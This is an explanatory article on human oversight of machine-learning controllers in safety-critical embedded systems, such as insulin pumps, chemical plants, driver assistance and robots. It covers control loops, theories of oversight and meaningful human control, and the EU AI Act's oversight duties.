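# Human oversight of machine-learning controllers in safety-critical embedded systems

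## Learned controllers on edge devices and the people around them

An embedded system is a computer built into a larger machine or installation, such as an insulin pump, a car, a chemical plant or a walking robot. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. For decades, engineers wrote the control software for these machines by hand, using equations and rules they could inspect. Now they train some of it on data instead. The people who wear, drive or supervise the machines have to oversee behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed and that is often too fast for them to respond to.

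### The control loop

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a device measures a physical process, computes a command and acts on the process. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, uses a heated room as an example. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, or desired temperature, to get the error. The controller uses the error to compute a command for an actuator, in this case the radiator valve. Cold air from outside is a disturbance, which pushes the temperature away from the setpoint independently of the controller. The next reading gives the controller feedback on the combined effect of the valve and the cold air. The loop period is the time between one command and the next.

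The simplest proportional controller multiplies the error by a constant. Suppose the valve opens by 20 percentage points for each degree of error. With a setpoint of 21 °C and a room at 18 °C, it opens to 60%. Someone opens a window, the room falls to 17 °C, and the valve goes to 80%. Such a controller usually settles a little below the setpoint, because at zero error it would shut the valve and the room would cool again. Engineers therefore add a term for the accumulated error and often another for its rate of change:

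u = Kp·e + Ki·Σ(e·Δt) + Kd·(Δe/Δt)

Here u is the command, e is the error, Δe is the change in error since the last reading, and Δt is the loop period. This is PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control. Apart from actuator limits, the constants Kp, Ki and Kd fully specify the controller.

The main alternative in insulin pumps is model predictive control, or MPC. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MPC controller uses a mathematical model to forecast glucose and picks the insulin doses that should keep the forecast near the target. It repeats the calculation with each new reading. In one randomised trial that the paper cites, MPC kept glucose in range (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, or mg/dL) 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID. The share of time in range is the usual score for these devices.

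A controller can issue commands much faster than the process it controls responds. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) reports that insulin systems adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, but rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak. At a five-minute period, the controller issues another 12 to 24 commands before the first dose peaks. If it did not account for the insulin still taking effect, it would keep adding more.

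### Three places for a trained model

In the most direct arrangement, the model computes the command itself. Roboticists call this model a policy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as the part of the robot that takes in the latest sensor data, such as camera images, joint positions and measured forces, and outputs the next motor command. In the systems the paper reviews, the policy is usually a neural network. Some policies learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Others learn by reinforcement, in which the robot tries actions, receives a score for the outcome and learns to favour actions that scored well.

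In a car, the model more often supplies the perception on which a conventional controller acts. In *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) describe automated driving as a chain of raw sensor processing, perception, localisation, prediction of what others will do, planning, and finally steering and braking signals. A network may handle only perception. The braking law can be short, hand-written and correct, and the car will still hit a pedestrian the network missed. The term "learned controller" therefore covers both models that compute the command and models that compute the estimate on which the command depends.

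A trained model can also stay outside the loop and tune a conventional controller. Researchers at the University of Virginia do something similar with a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the user that fine-tunes the user's artificial pancreas (sensor, pump and algorithm together) every two weeks. Users can also try out settings on the twin. *UVA's artificial pancreas uses 'digital twin' tech to improve diabetes control* reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77% in a six-month study. Another trial, listed by Veeva as *The Pediatric Artificial Pancreas Automated Initialization Trial*, uses an AI advisor to set and adapt pump parameters for children aged two to five through a cloud dashboard. The loop itself stays conventional, and a clinician can still read the settings, though they may have changed since the previous month.

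### What the edge device imposes

An edge device is the computer in or beside the machine that runs the model without relying on a remote server. Engineers keep the control loop local because a server may respond late or not at all, and a command that arrives too late is a fault even if it is correct. A balancing robot, for example, would fall while waiting. But the local computer is small. Ranjbar and colleagues list cost, space, timing and power as the constraints on embedded platforms, and they warn that a large model may exceed its time limit.

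Some of the models that fit on edge devices are very small. LATTE, a network that checks a car's internal message traffic for intrusions, takes up 1.4 megabytes and needs 193 microseconds per run. According to the systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, the Virginia group shrank the network in its insulin controller, AIDANET, from about 3,500 Kb to 11 Kb.

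Engineers have several standard ways to compress a network. They can store each weight (a number set by training) in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the memory to a quarter, delete weights that contribute little, or train a small network to imitate a large one. Each method produces a new function, so somebody has to check how far its output departs from the original's. When the Virginia group checked, the small network's dose was within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's in 99% of cases, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is close agreement, but a device that issues a command every five minutes issues 288 a day, so about three doses a day would differ by more than that, and the wearer cannot tell which ones.

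The weights normally stay fixed once the device is in use, since retraining takes data and computing power that a pump lacks, and the maker would have to test the result again. Insulin systems that adapt to their users mostly do so by adjusting a few quantities inside a hand-designed algorithm. CamAPS FX, for instance, updates its estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity, while Tandem's Control-IQ has no adaptive learning. Fixed weights help an overseer, the person whose job is to monitor the controller and who can change what it does, because the controller stays the same after it misbehaves.

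Even a local loop can contain a radio link. CamAPS FX runs on a smartphone and Diabeloop's DBLG1 on a handset, so readings and dose commands travel between separate devices on or near the body. The iLet and the Medtronic 780G run their algorithms on the pump itself. According to the Johner Institute, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of such devices to consider communication failures and delays, among other hazards. The pump may also lack a screen. Omnipod 5's pump is a disposable pod worn on the skin, which the user monitors through a separate controller or phone. If the phone's battery dies, the user is still wearing the pod but has no display.

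### Watching a controller that has no short description

An engineer can work out on paper what a PID controller will do next, and an experienced operator comes to expect a harder push the further the system is from its setpoint. Nobody can summarise a neural network that way. Even AIDANET, at 11 Kb, would hold nearly 3,000 weights if Kb means kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Vision networks have millions or billions of weights. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot find a large network's errors and gaps by inspecting its internals.

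The way such a model fails is more troublesome for an overseer. The National Academies warn that it cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that existing methods have difficulty determining whether a given input is covered. A network turns almost any input into an output of the right form, so it still produces a dose or a steering angle in a situation unlike anything in its training, and nothing in that number shows that it is unreliable. Designers can add separate software to detect unfamiliar inputs, but that software also has limits.

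Luo and colleagues describe how a robot can bring itself into a situation its demonstrations didn't cover. A policy trained on demonstrations makes a small error, and the gripper drifts slightly off the object. No demonstration started from that position, so the next command is worse, and the errors compound. Each movement may look ordinary to someone standing nearby.

Conventional controllers also fail without warning. PID responds only after glucose has changed, and MPC performs worse when its model does not fit the wearer, as Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out. But MPC forecasts glucose, so a person or program can compare the forecast with the next reading, which is not possible with a network that outputs only a command.

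The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a misclassified image does not necessarily cause an accident. Still, a network that processes 20 images a second and errs on 5% of them makes one error a second on average. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can compensate for isolated errors. But when the scene is unfamiliar, the same error may repeat in frame after frame, and the driver is needed in that case.

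### Four running examples

The loop periods below are representative values; real products vary around them.

| Example | Loop period | Commands per hour | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | 5 minutes | 12 | Wearer, family, clinicians |
| Chemical process | 1 second to several minutes | 3,600 at one second, 60 at one minute | Control-room operators, process engineers |
| Driving assistance | 50 milliseconds | 72,000 | Driver, passengers, other road users |
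| Balancing robot | 2 milliseconds | 1.8 million | Operator, bystanders |

The approved insulin pump systems that Royston and colleagues reviewed in 2025 mostly use MPC, PID or fuzzy logic (hand-written rules with graded conditions). These systems are "hybrid" because users still have to enter their meals. People don't do this reliably, and up to half of adolescents skip or delay their mealtime doses.

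The first clinical trial of a neural network that doses insulin took place in 2023. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a hotel and spent 20 hours on the network and 20 hours on an advanced conventional controller. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% without it, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation. According to the trial record in BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the network was an implementation of the same model predictive control (MPC) algorithm it was compared with. A faithful copy should give nearly equal results, so the trial is evidence that a network can reproduce a good controller with less computation, but not that it can find a better way to dose.

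In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, Pryor and colleagues (2025) next tested the 11 Kb network in six adults during a week of ordinary life. Time in range was 66.4%, compared with 63.3% in a week of their usual care, but time below range also rose, from 0.9% to 1.6%. With only six people, whose results varied by far more than three points, neither difference is conclusive. The week did show that the system could run outside a hotel, mostly without meal announcements, and cause no serious adverse event. A conventional design can do this too. Royston and colleagues cite a study in which 16 adolescents used an open-source system with no mealtime doses and averaged 81% in range.

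Isaacs (2026) writes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that neural-network systems had reached phase 3 trials by October 2026, although how quickly they adapt to day-to-day changes in activity remained uncertain. A new consensus framework requires a "fully closed-loop" system to work without mandatory meal or exercise announcements, and its lowest class corresponds to roughly 70% time in range. AIDANET fell just short, with 67.7% when it ran without announcements. MedTech Dive reports that MiniMed's Vivera algorithm averaged 73.8% without manual input in a feasibility study, and Insulet and Tandem are preparing rival products. A fully closed loop need not contain a neural network, so not all of these products are evidence about learned controllers.

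The Virginia group shrank the network to fit existing pump hardware. Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes the group's next trial, planned to start in May 2026, in which AIDANET instead runs on an iPhone with a wireless link to the pump. The phone is still an edge device, but its owner can leave it in another room.

**Chemical process.** In early 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, in a working plant for 35 days. Conventional control had not worked on this column, and operators had been setting its valves by hand. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the operators' job changed from adjusting the valves to monitoring the controller. Yokogawa reported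 that the controller used 40% less steam than manual operation, though the saving might have been smaller compared with a well-tuned MPC controller. Yokogawa has also offered the method for small industrial edge controllers installed beside the equipment.

**Driving assistance.** In 2016, engineers at the chip maker Nvidia trained a single network that ran on a computer in the car and turned camera images directly into steering commands. On a typical test drive, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Production cars have mostly kept separate stages for perception and control, with learned models in the early stages.

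The industry classifies automated driving by what the driver must still do. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed under certain conditions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must be prepared to intervene on request. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its approved domain. The National Academies placed most cars on the road in 2025 between Level 0, which has no automation, and Level 3, so most cars still need a driver.

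A robot on two legs or two wheels is an inverted pendulum. If its weight is at height l above the pivot, a small tilt grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/l)), where g is the acceleration of gravity and t is time. At a height of one metre, the tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds. A control loop that runs every two milliseconds can make about 110 corrections in that time.

Learned policies usually run more slowly than this, often at about 50 commands a second, and set targets for faster conventional control loops in the joints. This arrangement works well. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal, running a learned walking policy on its onboard computers, had climbed a Swiss hiking trail in 31 minutes. The signposted time was 35 minutes. A person chose the direction of travel, and the policy controlled where the robot placed its feet.

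Since then, much of the research has moved to general-purpose policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction as input. Luo and colleagues find that studies of self-improving robots are concentrated in manipulation (handling objects). Many recent policies output a short sequence of commands at once, called an "action chunk". If a chunk covers half a second and the robot completes it before taking a new observation, a hand that enters the workspace just after the chunk begins does not affect the policy's commands for nearly half a second.

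## What counts as human oversight of a control loop

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Operators at ENEOS Materials used to operate the distillation column by setting its valves by hand. Watching the learned controller that now sets them counts as oversight if the operators can act on what they see.

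Software can also monitor a controller with no person involved. For example, an insulin pump might refuse any single dose above 5 units. This rule may save a life, but it becomes part of human oversight only once the pump also alerts someone whose job is to respond.

People can be answerable for a machine without overseeing it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes answerability as being in a position to explain or justify an action, and separates it from accountability, which makes a person an appropriate target for blame or praise. A company director may have to explain a crash to an inquiry even if they could never have prevented it. In after-the-fact oversight, by contrast, the reviewer examines past behaviour to change what the controller does next.

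### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify people's roles by how they causally affect a process's output. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

The quickest way to tell approval from veto is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a pump calculates at 3 a.m. that its wearer needs two extra units of insulin. If the pump waits for approval, a sleeping wearer gets no dose, but if it gives the wearer 60 seconds to refuse, it then delivers the dose. Baum and Laux point out that the person's causal role differs in kind between the two, although an influential scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels. Neither default is always safe. Without the dose, the wearer's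 glucose may stay high all night, and a mistaken dose could push it dangerously low.

One person can be both a gate and a switch on the same machine. If a car asks the driver to confirm lane changes but picks its own route around traffic, the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The wearer of a hybrid insulin system is a gate for the mealtime dose and a switch for the background insulin, which the controller adjusts by itself. Calling a machine "human in the loop" therefore means little without saying which commands the term covers. A person can also be a gate only for commands that come slowly enough to approve, so a driver can confirm lane changes but could not approve 72,000 commands an hour.

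Baum and Laux call a person an overseer only if they are systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and are in a position to do both, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who approves every dose without looking is a gate in the loop but not an overseer. An operator who watches the column closely all night and rightly leaves it alone has still overseen the controller, because they would have corrected a bad command.

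### Correction in real time, after the fact and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which someone on the loop can correct a controller. In real-time oversight, the person watches the process and can intervene before an output takes effect. In after-the-fact oversight, the person reviews logs or results and changes how the controller will behave later. In oversight in advance, the person sets the limits within which the controller may act. (Their own terms are synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.)

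Oversight is real-time if a person can stop an action before it happens, even if the review takes hours. For example, if a plant keeps each batch in a tank until noon the next day, an engineer who can read the log and stop the release before then has real-time oversight of the release. If the batch has already left the plant, the same review can only improve later batches.

Baum and Laux use automatic emergency braking to explain oversight in advance. The car brakes too quickly for the driver to correct it. But if the driver can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance, perhaps within a range fixed by law, they have shaped beforehand what the car may do.

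Such a setting can determine whether a car crashes. In an invented example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h (v = 13.9 metres per second) and brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold that the driver has chosen. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds, braking starts 16.7 metres away, and with 1.8 seconds it starts 25 metres away. On a dry road, where the car might slow at a = 8 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 12.1 metres to stop, so both settings prevent a crash. On a wet road, at 5 m/s², it needs 19.3 metres. It then stops 5.7 metres short of the vehicle with the 1.8-second threshold, but hits it at about 18 km/h with the 1.2-second threshold. However, the earlier trigger can also cause unnecessary braking. If a slow vehicle ahead is turning off and will clear the lane with 1.5 seconds to spare, only the car with the earlier trigger brakes hard, which may surprise the driver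 behind.

The driver may have chosen the threshold months earlier, with no particular stop in mind. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Here the driver does not control the individual stop but has some control over how the car responds to obstacles in general.

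### A working definition and its layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that adds purpose and organisation to the causal role. Oversight is a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role and trained the person for it, so a visitor who sees a robot arm swing oddly and hits the emergency stop is not the robot's overseer, even though they prevented harm.

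Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, which contains the machine, its users and their organisation, from the oversight layer around it. People in the oversight layer observe, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then observe again. This cycle is itself a control loop that acts on the controller, and it can be too slow. In the paper's appendix on insulin delivery, the wearer checks the device several times an hour, while clinicians routinely review the data once a quarter. A controller that issues a command every five minutes issues 25,920 in 90 days, so a fault that only the clinician would recognise could recur many times before the review.

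Human oversight has at least three layers. The real-time layer consists of the wearer, a parent or a school nurse, who watches glucose trends, alarms and physical symptoms, and can override a dose, change a target or switch off the automation. The systemic layer consists of clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers, who look for patterns, such as high glucose after meals, and change the settings or the software. The compliance layer consists of people who enforce legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering the manufacturer to retrain a model.

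These layers describe roles, so one person can appear in several. The wearer of an insulin pump, for example, both uses and oversees it. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lack the critical distance to judge it, and they suggest adding an independent overseer at another layer. Here that could be the clinician, who is independent but sees the data late.

### When an overseer is effective

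The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Sterz and colleagues try to establish what "effectively" means. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet. The examples of failure in the table are theirs.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | The stop button does not work, or the override is open for only a split second |
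| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | The overseer has only a few seconds to understand a warning |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The overseer avoids overriding the system because each override requires a report |

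The overseer's knowledge can be incomplete. Someone wearing an insulin pump must be able to recognise that glucose is falling, that more insulin would be dangerous and that the pump has a suspend function, but need not know how the network arrives at a dose. Self-control does not require long deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits a robot's stop button by reflex, milliseconds before an injury, as having made a real decision.

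They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, a company cannot make someone morally responsible simply by naming them in a manual. If that person has no working control or cannot tell what the machine is doing, the person is neither effective nor morally responsible.

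An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives this link some support. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and a drone crash. This is evidence about how overseers perceive their role, but it does not show that people who meet the four conditions prevent more crashes.

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm. Oversight can meet all four conditions without reducing harm. A trained, alert and well-meaning operator with a working stop button meets all four, but if the controller makes one dangerous error in ten years, while the operator shuts the plant down needlessly twice a year and each restart carries its own risk, oversight may not reduce harm at all. The four conditions help find out why an arrangement fails,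 but a maker who wants to claim a benefit also has to count mistaken interventions.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed it into a philosophical account that also applies to machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have too little information, or too few options, to control anything. Their account sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

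Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system's behaviour would be different too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it failed when shown a husky in the snow.

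An insulin pump can fail in a similar way. If the wearer lies on the glucose sensor, it can give a falsely low reading, a known failure that Gaube and colleagues list. The controller then cuts the insulin even though the wearer's real glucose has not fallen.

The relevant people may include designers and legislators as well as the operator, so a car that keeps to the speed limit against its driver's wishes can still satisfy tracking. The relevant reasons can be more or less remote from the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that responds perfectly to every reason to slow down or yield, but misses the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control engineering, which emphasises the causal link between a controller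 and the thing it controls. Tracking depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour fits people's reasons, which is possible even when nobody is touching the wheel.

Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons may not single out one right action. For example, the wearer of an insulin pump wants to avoid dangerously low glucose tonight and long-term damage from high glucose. Those reasons rule out extreme glucose targets, but they may not settle whether the target should be 110 or 120 mg/dL, and then it is unclear which setting would count as tracking them.

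Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody here satisfies tracing, although the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge. The same could happen between the engineers who build an insulin pump and the person who wears it.

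### Three hard cases

While an insulin-pump user sleeps for eight hours, the controller issues 96 commands without any input from the wearer. The pump is within reach, so the wearer has the means to intervene, but a sleeping person has neither access to the facts nor self-control. An alarm can restore both, but a bad sensor reading, a lost signal or a flat battery can stop it from sounding. Severe low glucose can also make the wearer lose consciousness, leaving them unable to respond when a response is most needed. The wearer's low glucose does not impair a parent who receives the same alarm, and the working definition of Gaube and colleagues allows several people to share the task of oversight.

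Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would classify the alarm as passive oversight, in which people are not involved continuously but can act once the system flags an anomaly. Baum and Laux's stricter definition requires an overseer to be in a position to monitor consciously, which a sleeping wearer is not. The wearer is best described as having real-time oversight only of failures that trigger an alarm early enough for someone to wake and act. The wearer oversees the rest of the night in advance, by setting a glucose target before going to bed. Meaningful human control could last all night if the controller responds to the wearer's actual glucose level and the wearer or clinician understands the controller's limits.

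*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study, tested two steering arrangements. In one, the driver takes control by applying force to the wheel. A driver who has hands on the wheel but is reading a phone can still do this, and so is still on the loop in the causal sense. But the driver is not overseeing the car, because they don't know what is happening on the road. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel shows only that the driver could steer.

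Responsibility is harder to assign. By the reasoning about the drunk driver, it traces back to the decision to pick up the phone. But if the task is so monotonous that a normal person cannot stay attentive, Sterz and colleagues would say that the driver lacks self-control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would then also look to the designers, who ought to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. Kozlovski adds that naming a safety driver as the responsible person satisfies tracing only if that person has the training, and the car provides the means, to act on the responsibility.

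Suppose an engineer decided a year ago that a controller may open a column's steam valve to at most 70%. At one command a minute, the controller has since issued 525,600 commands within that limit, and the plant has switched to a raw material with different boiling points. If the engineer reads the logs and can still change the limit, this is oversight in advance. If the engineer has moved to another job and nobody has taken over, the limit still constrains the valve, but no one is overseeing it. The limit can be traced to a person, but that person understood the old process and may not know it has changed.

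Baum and colleagues would still hold the person who set the limits answerable, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. Sterz and colleagues make responsibility depend on sufficient knowledge, so an engineer who could not have learned of the new material would have a good defence. The two positions conflict only if "answerable" means "to blame" as well as "obliged to explain".

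### Is oversight in advance only design?

Manheim and Homewood would call the engineer's limit control, not oversight. In their terms, control is operational and happens before or during use, while oversight is part of governance or happens afterward. Their example is fuel injection in a car engine, which is too fast for human oversight and which engineers control by setting limits beforehand. The driver's brake setting would be control for the same reason. The wording matters because a manufacturer allowed to count limits as oversight can claim human oversight of a process that nobody watches.

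Manheim and Homewood also show that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A production line with a human inspector can be classed as an automated process under oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. They leave the choice to management but want it documented.

Kevin Baum is an author of all four of the other accounts (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*), so their agreement on many points is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent accounts would be. They still differ on what oversight includes. Sterz and colleagues include adjusting parameters but exclude engineering decisions and performance monitoring, whereas Gaube and colleagues put performance monitoring, and even redesign, in the systemic layer.

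Baum and Laux distinguish oversight in advance from ordinary design by three features that must occur together: it acts on a process already in service, it concerns a particular deployment rather than the product in general, and the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They therefore class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design. The distinction answers an objection they raise themselves, that every design choice constrains what a machine does later. An engineer who installs a smaller steam valve limits the controller, just as one who enters a 70% limit does.

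Baum and colleagues develop this reply into a cycle in which people set limits, let the system run, inspect the results and set limits again. The limits include when the system must call a person, so some oversight still happens in real time. The cycle builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder to do well, and more of the supervisor's useful work consists of planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues wrote about software agents that handle tasks such as correspondence, but Sheridan wrote about physical machines, so the argument applies fairly easily to control loops.

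The reply succeeds only if someone actually does the inspecting. Makers can update almost any software, so if the possibility of revision were enough, nearly every parameter would count as oversight. Baum and Laux count a person who sets limits as an overseer only if that person also meets their definition, which includes preparation and the ability to monitor. An insulin-pump wearer who changes the overnight target can see the effect the next morning. A driver whose car makes one emergency stop in five years can change the braking sensitivity at any time, but has almost no experience to base the change on.

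## The legal duty of human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26 to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including utilities, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the articles because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in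 October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Some controllers will stay outside the rules for longer. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An insulin pump launched in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the original Act treats a change as significant if the maker's first assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or purpose, so retraining the network might end the exemption.

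### Five abilities at 50 commands a second

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists five abilities the system must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list fits a system that produces a score or recommendation for someone to read, but it fits a fast controller less well.

A hypothetical powered exoskeleton moves the legs of a patient who is relearning to walk. A learned policy sends torque commands to the hip and knee motors every 20 milliseconds, or 90,000 times in a half-hour session. The exoskeleton is a medical device, so Article 14 will apply to it directly. The overseer is a physiotherapist who walks beside the patient.

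The physiotherapist must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation for anomalies. The article refers to the system's operation and not to each output, which nobody could monitor at 50 commands a second. The physiotherapist can watch the patient's gait, and a display could show how close the motors are to their limits. Understanding the system depends mostly on what the provider discloses. If the training data included no patient over 100 kg, the physiotherapist needs to know that before strapping in someone who weighs 115 kg.

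Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement applies particularly to systems that inform or advise people. The exoskeleton gives the physiotherapist no advice, so relying on it too much means no longer watching it. The duty is modest because it concerns only awareness of the bias, and a person who knows about a bias can still have it.

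The output is harder to interpret correctly here than with an insulin pump. A pump wearer can understand a dose of 0.3 units on its own, but a command of 14 newton metres at the left knee means little without the commands before and after it. The provider would have to present the commands in a readable form, such as the step they are meant to produce. The article mentions the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that it does not require anyone to invent new ones.

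The overseer must be able to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The physiotherapist can decide not to use the exoskeleton on a wet floor. Nobody can disregard or reverse a torque, because the motor has already applied it, and a wearer likewise cannot take back injected insulin. An override takes effect only from the next command. The article joins these options with "or", so a system that offers only some of them probably complies.

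Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the button simply cut the power, the patient would fall. The physiotherapist can only trigger the stop, and software must then lock the knees or lower the patient onto a chair at the speed of the control loop. A person's ability to stop a fast machine therefore depends on an automatic function that completes the stop.

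How much these requirements demand depends on the word "effectively". The rest of the article asks for measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. That is hard to reconcile with a reading in which a person must be able to prevent every harmful command, which would make most fast controllers illegal. The German engineering association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that the provider can build the measures in or leave some of them for the deployer to carry out.

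A very lenient reading also fails, because oversight under Article 14 must aim to prevent or minimise risk, and a button that someone presses after the patient has fallen does neither. On the most defensible reading, the provider must show which risks the person reduces, such as a gait that deteriorates over several minutes, and what protects the patient from risks that develop faster. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the article does not yet apply.

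### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, authority gives an overseer part of their causal power, and competence and training give them epistemic access. Support might mean enough staff for regular breaks, which would help with self-control. Nothing in Article 26 corresponds to Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions.

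The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think normal use presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system at work. A clinic would not meet these duties if it named a physiotherapist in a document and then gave that person six patients to watch at once.

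The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who wears an insulin pump at home therefore oversees it in the ordinary sense but has no duties under Article 26. It is debatable whether the prescribing clinic counts as the deployer. If it does not, there is no deployer to implement oversight measures, so the provider would have to build them all into the pump.

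Article 4 imposes a separate duty concerning the AI literacy of staff in general. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26 still applies to the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system.

### Which controllers count as safety components

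A controller inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the product or a regulated product itself, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The amendment excludes assessments that concern only risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, so a wireless link alone cannot make a thermostat high-risk.

The new definition of "safety component" covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Union's lawmakers added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. They argued that the old wording was unclear and could cover too many systems.

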